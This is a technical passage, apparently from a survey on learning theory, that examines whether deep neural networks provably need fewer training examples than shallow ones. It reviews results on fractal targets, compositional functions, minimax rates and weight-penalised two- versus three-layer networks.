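To prove that shallow learners need more data, we also need a lower bound on the number of training examples they require. Bounds on network size do not provide one, but Parkinson and colleagues use Daniely's function to derive one for shallow learners that penalise large weights.

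### Deep networks may not learn these targets either

A more damaging objection to using such functions as evidence for depth is that a deep network that computes the target is useless to a practitioner if gradient descent cannot find it.

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this problem with fractals, which contain smaller and smaller copies of themselves. The simplest case is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on for n rounds. Positive examples lie in the 2^n intervals that remain, and negative examples lie in the gaps. A deep network can fold the two halves of the set onto each other, as the tent map does, and treat them as one from then on. It classifies every example correctly with 2n + 1 layers of width 10. A two-layer network needs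 on the order of 2^n units because it has to separate the intervals one by one.

How well a shallow network can approximate the labels depends on which gaps contain the negative examples. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an approximation curve P(j), which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the gaps from the first j rounds. Half of all examples are positive, so the curve starts at ½. If the negative examples are spread evenly over five rounds, P(1) is 0.6 and P(2) is 0.7, and a shallow network can do fairly well. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, the curve stays at ½ until the last round.

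In the second case, the gradient is close to zero at the start of training. After n′ rounds, the remaining intervals have a total length of (2/3)^n′. Once n′ is large enough, a randomly initialised network is unlikely to bend inside any of them, so it is a straight line on each interval. The positive and negative examples inside an interval have the same average position, so their effects on the gradient cancel. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no weight's derivative exceeds 5(P(n′) − ½) in size, where n′ can be any level above log(4tk²/δ)/log(3/2) for a network with t layers of width k. With five layers of width 100 and δ = 0.01, the smallest such n′ is 42. If all the negative examples lie in later gaps, the gradient is exactly zero and the error is ½.

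They then concluded more generally that, for Cantor distributions, the initial gradient of a deep network is exponentially small if the error of shallower networks is exponentially close to ½. They conjectured that this link between shallow approximation and deep training holds for all distributions.

The proof covers exact gradients at the start of training. A network trained on a finite sample receives slightly noisy gradients and may drift away from its starting point. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that such a network is still very unlikely to reach a good solution, because the loss is flat almost everywhere, but they do not prove this.

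Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks of various depths on two-dimensional fractals built in five rounds, using 50,000 training examples. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks were more accurate and used their weights more efficiently, and a wide enough network of depth 5 made almost no errors. When more of the negative examples lay in small gaps, the best depth-5 networks did much worse. On one fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, this shift made no difference to wide networks. They suggest that the triangle has too few pieces to be hard. All the networks trained on the same number of examples, so the experiment does not show how much more data a shallow network would have needed.

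### What is proved about learnability and what is conjectured

Two years later, *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument beyond fractals. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with labels y of +1 and −1, so a predictor that always answers 0 has a loss of 1. A family of predictors weakly approximates a target if some member has a loss of at most 1 − 1/p(n), where p is a polynomial and n measures the difficulty of the problem. This is a very weak requirement, since a loss of 1 − 1/n¹⁰ would satisfy it.

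Their first theorem assumes exact gradients and inputs spread uniformly over a cube. If three-layer networks of greater than polynomial width cannot even weakly approximate the target, gradient descent on a network of any depth makes almost no progress in polynomially many steps.

Suppose the target, based on the tent map, alternates between +1 and −1 on intervals of length 2^(−n). Early progress in training again depends on the average of the target times g(x), the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. With standard starting weights, g changes slowly, say with a slope of at most L. On two neighbouring intervals the target has opposite signs while g is nearly the same, so their contributions almost cancel. The average is therefore at most L/2^(n+1) in size, or about L divided by two million for n = 20. Malach and colleagues also proved that networks of polynomial width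 with at most √n layers cannot weakly approximate this target, so by their theorem even a network deep enough to represent the target does not learn it.

The theorem treats the number of inputs as fixed, because the width it requires of the three-layer networks grows exponentially with that number. It also assumes activation functions with smooth derivatives, which ReLU does not have, though Malach and colleagues expect that the proof can be adapted. The theorem does not cover training on one random example at a time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* proved that such training can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so an unconditional proof that it fails is out of reach.

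The other main theorem concerns statistical-query algorithms, which receive averages over the whole distribution instead of individual examples. For each query, the algorithm can choose any function q of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q to within a tolerance τ. An efficient algorithm makes polynomially many queries, with a tolerance no smaller than one over a polynomial. Most machine learning methods fit this description, because they use the data only through averages. Gaussian elimination, which solved parity from 30 examples, does not, because it combines individual examples.

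Malach and colleagues proved that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can weakly learn a class of targets if and only if a kernel method with polynomially many fixed features can weakly approximate every target in the class. Kernel methods of this size cannot do this for the subset parities, so no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn them.

Their conjecture replaces the kernel method with a two-layer network. The conjecture is that if two-layer networks of polynomial width cannot approximate a sufficiently rich class of targets, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the class. The class must be rich because an algorithm can learn a single known function by returning it without looking at any data. Malach and colleagues give one supporting example, in which the input is two bit strings and the label depends on whether both strings have a one at an even or odd number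 of positions within an unknown subset. Small three-layer networks compute every target in this class, but two-layer networks of polynomial width cannot even weakly approximate the targets with large subsets. No efficient statistical-query algorithm learns the class.

If gradient descent fails on a target at every depth, that target cannot show that deep networks trained in the usual way need less data. As with parity, a larger sample would not help. A useful target for comparing depths would have to be partly learnable by a shallow network.

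Deeper networks can learn some functions that shallow ones cannot closely approximate. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) proves that networks whose depth grows as log d can learn certain functions from polynomially many examples, while constant-depth networks of polynomial width, with smooth activations and limited weights, cannot closely approximate them. Part of those functions consists of products of two inputs, which shallow networks can learn. Malach and colleagues note that two-layer networks also seem able to weakly approximate the functions of Eldan and Shamir and of Daniely, so neither theorem rules out learning them, but they leave open whether deeper networks can learn them to high accuracy.

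### Is wild oscillation necessary?

Real targets rarely change sign thousands of times over a short distance, so a gap that exists only for such functions would matter little. The usual measure of how rapidly a function varies is its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope in any direction. This constant is 2^k for the k-fold tent map, and it grows as a power of the input dimension d for the targets used by Eldan and Shamir and by Daniely.

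Rescaling can always reduce a function's slope. Dividing a function with slope L by L gives it slope 1, but also divides all the errors by L. Stretching the inputs by a factor of L also gives slope 1, but the inputs then cover a region L times as wide. When Daniely's function is rescaled to slope 1 on a ball of radius 1, the lower bound holds only for errors of order 1/d³, which is 1/8,000 for d = 20. It is then unclear whether the shallow network's difficulty comes from the number of inputs or from the accuracy required.

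Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, therefore asked whether two layers can still need exponentially more units than three when the slope, accuracy and radius do not depend on d. They proved that the answer is no for radial functions. A two-layer network of width (d/ε)^q, with q of order ε^(−9), can approximate any radial function of slope 1 on the unit ball to within ε. This width is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, although the exponent is on the order of a billion for ε = 0.1. They also proved that no bound on the width can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

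Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, answered the question with a non-radial function. They start with a function that takes two strings of d bits and returns the parity of the number of positions where both have a one. Shrinking all 2^(2d) pairs of strings to fit inside the unit ball leaves neighbouring pairs only 1/(4√d) apart, so the slope would still grow with d. To prevent this, they add 2d further inputs that don't affect the label but place each pair at least 0.4 away from every other. The slope then no longer grows with d, and each pair becomes a tiny cube of possible inputs.

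A three-layer ReLU network of width 2d computes this target exactly. For each position i, with the bits at their original scale, two units in the first hidden layer form ReLU(4xᵢ + 4yᵢ − 5) − ReLU(4xᵢ + 4yᵢ − 6), which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The ReLU units in the second hidden layer form a zigzag function that maps the sum of these outputs to its parity. A two-layer network has a mean squared error above 1/400 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. For comparison, always answering ½ gives an error of ¼.

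For the lower bound, Safran, Reichman and Valiant show how to turn a two-layer network that is right on most inputs into one that is right on all of them. They use random bits to alter each input without changing its label, feed many altered copies to the network and average its answers. The result is still a two-layer network, and by a 1993 theorem on circuits of threshold units, such a network must be exponentially large.

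So a gap in units can arise without rapid oscillation, but only if the input distribution is unusual. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) cites a result by Hsu, Sanford and others that two-layer networks of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy when the inputs are spread uniformly over a cube. The 2024 construction avoids this result by placing the inputs in exponentially many separate clusters.

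A gap in units does not imply a gap in data for functions with a gentle slope either. Suppose that only an unknown subset of the d positions affects the label. If we replace each pair of bits with a single bit that is 1 when both are 1, the problem becomes subset parity, which Gaussian elimination solves. The new bits are 1 only a quarter of the time, so wrong subsets are somewhat harder to rule out than before. Even so, for d = 20, the chance that a wrong subset still fits after forty examples is about one in 5,000. Writing the answer as a two-layer network requires exponentially many units or exponentially large weights, but no more examples.

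We don't yet know whether gradient descent can learn the 2024 target from data. Safran, Reichman and Valiant are hopeful because the three-layer solution is so small and simple. Malach and colleagues' result on unknown subsets gives some reason for doubt, since it concerns nearly the same functions on plain bit strings. However, their result does not apply to a single fixed target.

Safran's 2026 paper extends the gap in units to every pair of depths k and k + 1, where k is at least 2. For each pair, there is a function that a (k + 1)-layer network computes with a width of order d⁴, but on which every k-layer network of width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. For d = 20 and k = 3, the error bound applies to all three-layer networks with up to 13,107 units per layer, whatever their weights. No one had previously proved an exponential gap between two fixed depths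 when the shallower network had three or more layers.

The proof builds the hard function for k + 1 layers from 2^d tiny copies of the hard function for k layers. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, and Safran places the copies so that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. A first layer of width w is therefore nonlinear inside at most wd copies. Inside the others it is linear and can merge with the next layer, so the network has to fit those copies with one layer fewer. Repeating the argument removes one layer at a time until only a linear function is left.

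This construction again has an exponential scale. With the slope held at 1, all the inputs lie at a distance from the origin that is exponential in a multiple of d³, and shrinking them to a ball of constant radius would make the slope exponential instead. This is hard to avoid when the shallower network has four or more layers, because Vardi and Shamir proved that a similar gap at moderate scale would then settle long-standing open problems about threshold circuits. That barrier does not apply to comparing three layers with four, which Safran proposes as the natural next step.

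## Functions composed of small parts: parameter counts turned into data counts

Few targets outside theory papers oscillate exponentially often. Many real tasks, however, seem to break down into small steps that each use only a few earlier results, and a deep network can carry out such steps one layer after another. Theorists call targets of this kind compositional functions. An example with four inputs is

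f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = h₃(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)).

Each of the parts h₁, h₂ and h₃ has two inputs, and the function's diagram is a binary tree. If the number of inputs d is a power of two, a full tree has d − 1 parts on log₂ d levels. Any function is a composition if a single part may take all d inputs, so the assumption rules out some functions only when every part has few inputs, a property called compositional sparsity.

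### How many units a tree needs

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2017), in *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?*, assume that every part has r bounded derivatives and require an error of at most ε at every input. Their theorems give on the order of ε^(−d/r) units for a two-layer network and (d − 1)ε^(−2/r) for a deep network with the same wiring as the tree. Ignoring constants, for r = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 units for the two-layer network and 70 for the deep one when d = 8, and 100 million and 150 when d = 16.

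The deep network's exponent contains 2 instead of d because no piece of the network has to approximate a function of more than two variables. Each part gets its own small two-layer network, whose size depends on r and ε but not on d. The errors of these small networks stay under control on the way up the tree. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ approximate h₁, h₂ and h₃ to within ε. Then

|h₃(h₁, h₂) − P₃(P₁, P₂)| ≤ |h₃(h₁, h₂) − h₃(P₁, P₂)| + |h₃(P₁, P₂) − P₃(P₁, P₂)|.

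The last term is at most ε. The term before it is the error that h₃ passes on from its inputs, which is also at most ε because the parts in this class are too flat to magnify an error. Each level therefore adds at most ε, so a tree with eight inputs has an error of at most 3ε. If every part could double an error, the bound would be 7ε, or (d − 1)ε in general, which is still linear in d.

The network's wiring diagram only has to contain the target's diagram, not match it exactly. Mhaskar and colleagues have convolutional networks in mind, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below. These networks also reuse the same weights at every position, but the theorem does not require this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they report that simple convolutional networks do about equally well with or without shared weights.

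The shallow rate has a weaker basis than the deep one. It is the best possible for the class of all functions of d variables with r derivatives, but compositional functions are only a small part of that class. Mhaskar and colleagues apply the rate to them because a shallow network cannot exploit their structure. But the sum x₁ + … + x₈ is also a binary tree, and a shallow network computes it exactly with two ReLU units. They concede that addition gives depth no advantage. Proving an exponential lower bound requires a particular composition that shallow networks need exponentially many units to approximate. Daniely's function from the previous section, which multiplies pairs of inputs, adds the products and takes a sine, is one example, although its sine is far steeper than this class allows.

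### From parameters to examples

The paper's abstract goes further, claiming exponentially lower sample complexity for deep networks and saying that the theorem "proves an old conjecture by Bengio". The conjecture, which Mhaskar and colleagues quote from Bengio and LeCun, is that most functions with a compact deep representation have no compact shallow one, so it concerns the size of the network rather than the amount of training data.

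For data, they rely on a textbook bound. If a network has W parameters of k bits each, then with probability at least 1 − δ its training and test errors differ by at most ε_G once the number of examples reaches

(2/ε_G²)(kW ln 2 + ln(2/δ)).

This closely resembles the finite-class bound in the opening section. The parameter count enters both in the same way, through the 2^(kW) functions that kW bits can describe.

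In the example with eight inputs, each shallow unit has ten parameters and each deep unit has four, so the shallow network has 100,000 parameters and the deep one has 280. With k = 32, ε_G = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 444 million examples for the shallow network and 1.2 million for the deep one. Mhaskar and colleagues divide such a bound for the deep network by the one for the shallow network and conclude that the deep network needs about ε^d times as many examples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network would need about 10^10,000 times as many examples as the deep one.

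The division is not valid because each bound gives a number of examples that is enough, and the true requirement may be far smaller. A larger upper bound therefore does not show that a network needs more data. For example, when the target is the sum of eight inputs, linear regression finds it from nine noise-free examples, and the result is a two-layer network with two hidden units. The 444 million is still a correct upper bound for the wide network, and it would double if the network were twice as wide. Proving a gap requires a lower bound for a shallow learning rule on compositional targets, which the paper does not give.

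The paper's experiment doesn't provide the missing evidence either. Mhaskar and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, each on 60,000 examples of the function 2(2cos²x − 1)² − 1, and report that the deeper ones did better. They also report that training and test errors were very similar, which suggests that the shallower networks did worse for some reason other than a shortage of data.

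### What statisticians have proved

Statisticians had been studying the data question directly, through nonparametric regression. There, the learner estimates an unknown function from its noisy values at n random inputs, without assuming a formula for it. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case squared error over a class of target functions as n grows. For functions of d variables with smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives), it is n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

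Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, found the corresponding rate for compositions. If every part has at most t inputs and smoothness β ≥ 1, the rate is

n^(−2β/(2β+t)),

and d has disappeared from the exponent. When the parts differ, the slowest one sets the rate. A rough part higher up also counts against the parts below it: if its smoothness is ½, it halves theirs. Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep ReLU networks reach this rate up to a factor of log³ n, and that no method of any kind can beat it. The networks have a depth of order log n, and most of their weights are zero. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, also show that multilayer networks can escape the curse under a structural assumption on the target.

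For β = 2 and a squared error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, a target with binary-tree structure needs about 1,000 examples whatever the value of d. A target with no known structure needs a million for d = 8 and ten billion for d = 16. These figures compare two kinds of target, not two kinds of learner. A deep network would also need the ten billion examples if the target had no structure.

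The upper bound also assumes that training brings the network's training error close enough to the lowest that the architecture allows. Schmidt-Hieber proved that a network reaches the optimal rate if and only if this condition holds, and left open whether gradient descent meets it.

### Lower bounds for shallow methods

Schmidt-Hieber's paper proves a lower bound for one shallow method, the wavelet series. It writes the target as a weighted sum of fixed, localized waves and estimates each weight by averaging over the data. The targets have the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is a function of one variable with smoothness α ≤ 1. With n samples, deep networks achieve an error rate of n^(−2α/(2α+1)) up to logarithms, while a wavelet series cannot do better than n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

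The reason is that the target varies along a single diagonal while the waves are small in all d directions, so it takes a great many of them to build it. At scale 2^(−j) there are on the order of 2^(jd) waves, and for the worst h a fixed share of their weights all have squares of order 2^(−j(2α+d)). Estimating a weight adds an error of at least 1/n, and leaving it out adds its square. At the scale where these two costs are equal, 2^(j(2α+d)) = n, and the total error is of order

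2^(jd)/n = n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

With α = 1 and d = 8, the rates alone suggest that the wavelet series needs ten billion examples to reach a squared error of 0.01, while the network needs 1,000.

The constants undermine this comparison because they depend on d. The "fixed share" of waves in the proof is at most one in (4d)^d, which is about one in a trillion for d = 8. The proved lower bound on the error is smaller by the same factor, so it shrinks faster than exponentially as d grows. The theorem therefore shows that, for each fixed d, the wavelet series improves more slowly as data accumulate, but it does not show that the number of examples needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with d. The constant in Schmidt-Hieber's upper bound also depends on d.

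Parity shows that kernel methods can need exponentially many examples to learn a function composed of small parts. With bits written as +1 and −1, a binary tree can compute the parity of any subset. Each part at the lowest level multiplies its two inputs, passes on one of them, or outputs 1, and each higher part multiplies its two inputs. Hsu's bound from the section on parity has no hidden constant, so we can calculate that a kernel method needs about 944,000 examples to guarantee a small error on every subset parity of 20 bits. However, the learner that needed only 30 examples was Gaussian elimination, not a deep network.

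Hayakawa and Suzuki's *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* explains why the problem extends to all linear estimators, which predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, using weights that depend only on the inputs. Examples are kernel ridge regression and the local averaging in the opening section. The error due to noise is the same for every target, and the systematic error on an average of two targets is the average of the two systematic errors. The squared error on the average is therefore never larger than on the harder of the two, so any error guarantee for a class of targets also holds for every mixture of them.

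A linear estimator cannot benefit from knowing that the target is unmixed. Mixtures of functions that each vary in one direction can come close to almost any function of d variables, so the estimator has to do about as badly on the simple functions as on the complicated ones. For a class of piecewise constant functions, Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that linear estimators cannot beat an error of n^(−1/2), while deep networks reach n^(−1) up to logarithms, which is a polynomial gap. Getting an error of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 examples with a linear estimator and 100 with a deep network.

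*Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (2019) gives similar lower bounds for targets that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. Both results assume that training finds a good fit. *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (2020) removes that assumption by analyzing training by gradient descent with added noise, and again shows that every linear estimator does worse. Its lower bound on the error of linear estimators approaches n^(−1/2) in high dimensions.

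### Two-layer networks escape these bounds

Hayakawa and Suzuki treat linear estimators as representative of shallow methods, but these estimators are not representative of two-layer networks with trained hidden units, which learn their features from labelled data. Schmidt-Hieber's example of a function that wavelet series estimate poorly is h(x₁ + … + x_d). A two-layer network can easily approximate this function by giving every hidden unit the same input weights and a different bias, which reduces the problem to one variable.

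Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, prove how fast the error of two-layer networks falls with more data when they are trained with a penalty on the squared weights. On the class of targets that naturally suits them, these networks reach the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors and avoid the curse of dimensionality. Linear methods, including kernels, necessarily suffer from it on the same class. The result doesn't cover every binary tree, so it leaves open how two-layer networks do on the trees outside that class. But it does mean that one can't extend a lower bound from kernels to two-layer networks.

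*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) gives a sharper example of the same point. It compares a trained two-layer network with the neural tangent kernel of a deeper one. This kernel describes a very wide network under lazy training, in which the hidden features barely move. The target was the parity of 4 bits out of 30. With 10,000 examples, the kernel's test error was 1.01, no better than always answering 0, and the two-layer network's was 0.0000003. The kernel came from a network of depth 4, but the two-layer network did better because its features could change.

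When the targets were smooth (cosine waves with up to five half-periods), both methods learned quickly, and the kernel was more accurate with 5,000 examples.

Ganguli and Constantinescu also state an exponential lower bound for the L-fold tent map. They say that regression with the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples, while the best possible method on networks of that size needs between L³ and L⁴. The kernel favors low frequencies at every depth, and the L-fold tent map is concentrated at frequency 2^(L−1). An exponential requirement is plausible, since a smooth interpolator needs examples in most of the oscillations. But 4^L is best read as a heuristic, because the proof relies on a bound for the worst function of a given complexity, which doesn't necessarily hold for the tent map.

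### Fully connected and very wide networks

Schmidt-Hieber's networks have mostly zero weights, and practitioners rarely train such networks. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network* (2019) obtained the same kind of rate for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, reached it within a more general framework from econometrics that had previously given a slower one. A fully connected layer of width H has about H² weights, so a wide construction wastes parameters. Tang rebuilt the approximating network with roughly the square root of the earlier width. For parts with at most d* inputs, the squared error falls as

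n^(−2β/(2β+d*)) · log⁴ n.

Tang notes that the leading constant does not depend directly on d. It does depend on the number of nodes in the diagram, including the d inputs. Tang also says that in empirical economics it is often hard to justify assuming that the target is compositional, and easier to check whether the data lie near a low-dimensional surface.

These rates still come from counting parameters, so they don't cover networks with more weights than examples. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) limit the size of the weights instead. For each layer they take the square root of the sum of squared weights, with a small adjustment for biases, and require the product over all layers to be at most K. The error from having only n examples is then of order K/√n, however wide the network is. A larger K increases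 this error but lets the network approximate the target better, so the best K balances the two effects.

For a binary tree whose parts have smoothness α, the resulting bound on the squared error falls as

n^(−α/(C·log₂ d + 2α)),

where C depends on the smoothness of the parts but not on d. Since d enters the exponent only through its logarithm, and the other factors in their approximation bound grow polynomially, the number of examples that this bound calls for grows more slowly than exponentially in d. This is closer to what the claim about depth requires than a rate with an unexamined constant.

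The drawback is a very slow rate. With α = 2, the constant C is 8, and for d = 8 the error falls as n^(−1/14). Parameter counting gives n^(−2/3) for the same tree. Even a method that ignores the tree and uses only smoothness can achieve n^(−1/3). Among powers of two, d = 128 is the first at which the new bound is faster than the smoothness-only rate. Huang and colleagues say they do not know whether their rates are optimal, and matching lower bounds are an open problem.

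### Does every useful function have small parts?

All of this would matter little if compositional targets were rare. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, argues that they include every function a computer can calculate efficiently. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of parts in which no path loops back.)

Poggio fixes a precision, so that inputs and outputs are strings of bits, and assumes that a program computes the output in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. He then writes out the program's steps one after another, as Livni and colleagues did to turn programs into networks. Each step depends on only a few memory cells, so the result is a circuit with polynomially many logic gates, each with at most three inputs, and a few ReLU units can reproduce each gate. By the same counting as in the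 opening section, polynomially many examples are enough to learn such a circuit if computing time is unlimited.

The reply to Poggio is that a function can be composed of small parts and still be out of reach for any practical learner. A cipher with a fixed key can be computed efficiently, so it has a small circuit, but its designers try to ensure that nobody can reconstruct it from examples. Parities of subsets of the input bits have even smaller circuits, but gradient descent fails to learn them at any depth when the subset is large. In both cases the examples may contain enough information to identify the function, but the search for it fails.

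Poggio's theorem about learning, based on earlier work by Malach, shows that a linear or shallow model can learn any efficiently computable function from polynomially many examples by predicting one token at a time. But the training sequences include the result of every gate. For parity, they would list the running answer after each bit, and the learner would only have to discover how one bit changes it. Ordinary training data contain only the input and the final label. The theorem is also not evidence that learning requires a deep model, because a shallow model applied repeatedly is enough once the data include the intermediate steps.

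Ganguli and Constantinescu had the same problem with the tent map. From about five folds onward, none of their training runs recovered it, although a network with two units per layer can compute it exactly. They tried deeper and wider networks, shortcut connections between layers, smooth activation functions and several optimizers, but every run settled at a squared error of about 1/12, the error from always predicting the mean. A two-layer network did learn the parity of four bits, which also has a small composition, with ordinary training. They leave open which compositional targets gradient descent can learn. Other researchers had already begun studying this with random discrete hierarchies and with compositional targets on Gaussian inputs.

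## Two layers against three when weights are penalised: a proved exponential gap

The lower bounds on data in the earlier sections apply to kernels and other methods with fixed features. Parkinson and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for two-layer networks in which every weight is trainable. They also proved that three-layer networks can learn the same targets from polynomially many examples. Both kinds of network can have any number of units, but training penalises large weights in both.

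### What a function costs at a given depth

Practitioners often train networks with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of all the squared weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the penalty favours the setting with the smallest sum. Parkinson and colleagues therefore give each function f a representation cost at each depth L:

R_L(f) = the smallest possible (sum of squared weights and biases)/L,

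taken over all L-layer ReLU networks, of any width, that compute f. Training with weight decay then amounts to looking for the function that minimises

training error + λ·R_L(f),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a two-layer network, multiplying a unit's input weights by t and dividing its output weight by t leaves the function unchanged. If the input weights have length ‖w‖ (counting the bias as one of them) and the output weight is a, the rescaled unit contributes (t²‖w‖² + a²/t²)/2 to the cost. The minimum over t is |a|·‖w‖, reached when the two terms are equal. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026), which develops a general theory of such penalties, uses the same rescaling. Apart from a small term for the output bias, the two-layer cost of a function is therefore the smallest possible sum of |a|·‖w‖ among all sets of units that compute it.

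With one input variable, and ignoring biases, this sum measures how much the graph bends. The absolute value of x bends once, where its slope changes from −1 to 1, so its sum is 2. A sawtooth that swings between −1 and 1, completing n cycles as its input goes from −1 to 1, has 2n bends inside that interval, and its slope changes by 4n at each. Its sum is about 8n², or roughly 29,000 for 60 cycles. Rapid oscillation in one variable therefore doesn't by itself make the sum exponentially large.

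The minimum weight penalties needed to represent a function at different depths are not on the same scale. Doubling a function doubles its two-layer penalty but, ignoring biases, multiplies its three-layer penalty by only about 1.6, because the increase is spread over three layers instead of two. A function with a small three-layer penalty and a large two-layer penalty may therefore still need the same amount of data at both depths. Finding out requires counting the training examples needed at each depth.

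### The two learning rules

A learner that penalises weights tries to keep both its training error and its weight penalty low. A network is a best trade-off, or Pareto optimal, if no other network of the same depth is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Every minimiser of the weight-decay formula is a best trade-off, whatever the value of λ.

Parkinson and colleagues give two-layer networks an advantage in the comparison. Alice, who uses two-layer networks, considers all the best trade-offs for her sample and returns the one with the lowest test error. No real learner could do this, because it requires knowing the target. A lower bound for Alice therefore applies to every λ and every method of tuning it.

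Bob, who uses three-layer networks, has no such help. He sets a tolerance θ and returns the lowest-cost three-layer network with a training error of at most θ. An approximate solution is enough, because the guarantee still holds, with a larger constant, if his training error is at most 2θ and his cost is at most twice the minimum. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on whether a lowest-cost three-layer network always exists, which is an open question.

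### The target and the theorem

Each input is a pair of random unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions, so the network receives 2d numbers. The target is

f(x, x′) = ψ(√d·⟨x, x′⟩),

where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 and is zero outside that interval. The inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d in size. Multiplying it by √d spreads it over the sawtooth, and about two-thirds of inputs land between −1 and 1. The target is a modified version of Daniely's function and oscillates much less: for d = 20 it has 60 cycles, where Daniely's sine has 8,000.

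The theorem has two parts. For some constant C > 0 and all large enough d, Alice's expected squared error is at least 0.0001 if she has fewer than 2^(Cd) examples. Bob's squared error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once he has on the order of

d¹⁵·log(1/δ)/ε²

examples and sets θ = ε/4.

### Why Alice memorises

Alice, the two-layer learner, fails because her network can fit the sample with small weights but needs exponentially larger ones to express the target. Since large weights are penalised, she chooses a network that merely fits the sample unless the sample is enormous.

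A two-layer network can memorise a sample by using one spike per example. Each spike is a narrow triangle made from three ReLU units. It has the right height at its own example and is zero outside a thin, flat slab. Each input is a pair of unit vectors, so all inputs lie on a sphere of radius √2. A thin slab centred on the plane tangent to this sphere at one example contains only a small cap of the sphere around that example. If the examples are all at least η apart, a slab extending η²/(2√2) to either side of the plane contains no other example. Narrower spikes have to be steeper, and the weight penalty for a spike is at most 8 divided by the half-width of its slab.

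In high dimensions, random points are rarely close together. The chance that any two of n examples lie within η of each other is less than n²·η^(d−1), so the spikes can be fairly wide. With probability at least ½, a network of 3n units fits the whole sample exactly at a cost of at most

32√2·n^((d+3)/(d−1)).

The exponent is 1.21 for d = 20 and 1.04 for d = 100, so the weight penalty for memorising the examples grows only slightly faster than their number. For d = 100, the penalty for memorising a million examples is at most about 79 million.

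The network Alice returns has a weight penalty no larger than that of this memorising network. Otherwise, the memorising network would have a smaller penalty and no more training error, so Alice's choice would not be a best trade-off.

The proof must still show that no two-layer network with such a small weight penalty comes close to the target. It first compares the sawtooth with polynomials of degree below 2d. Such a polynomial changes sign at most 2d − 1 times, so it keeps the same sign throughout at least d + 1 of the 3d cycles. In each of those cycles, the sawtooth has the opposite sign half of the time. The polynomial therefore misses a fixed share of the target, so a good approximation must also include a part of degree 2d or higher.

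Hidden units are very inefficient at supplying the missing share. Because the target depends only on an inner product, its part of any given degree is spread evenly over N uncorrelated patterns, where N is the number of independent waves of that degree on the sphere. A single unit responds to one direction in x and one in x′, so it can match only one of these patterns. Its overlap with the target's part of that degree is therefore at most of the order of its weight penalty divided by √N. This resembles the parity argument, in which a fixed feature could not correlate with many uncorrelated targets at once. For degree 2d, N is greater than 2^d, so a two-layer network needs an exponentially large total weight penalty to capture the missing share.

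For d = 100, the inequality in the proof implies that any two-layer network with a squared error below 0.00027 has a weight penalty above 10³⁷. Memorising the sample incurs a smaller penalty until the sample reaches about 4 × 10³⁴ examples. In general, Alice's error is at least 0.00027 whenever a memorising network with a low enough penalty exists. Such a network exists at least half of the time, so the expected error is above 0.0001.

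The large weights matter because Alice's rule avoids them. They would not otherwise be a problem, since, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, an exponentially large number takes only polynomially many bits to store.

### Why Bob learns

A second hidden layer makes the target cheap, because the network can compute the inner product first and apply the sawtooth afterwards. For unit vectors,

⟨x, x′⟩ = ½·[(x₁ + x′₁)² + … + (x_d + x′_d)²] − 1.

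Bob's first hidden layer can approximate each of the d squares with 2K ReLU units, and his second can compute the sawtooth exactly with 6d + 2 units. The largest error is of order d^(5/2)/K, so a large enough K brings the training error below θ. The weight penalty stays of order d^(5/2) however large K is, because a finer approximation to a parabola replaces a few sharp bends with many slight ones, which hardly changes the total amount of bending.

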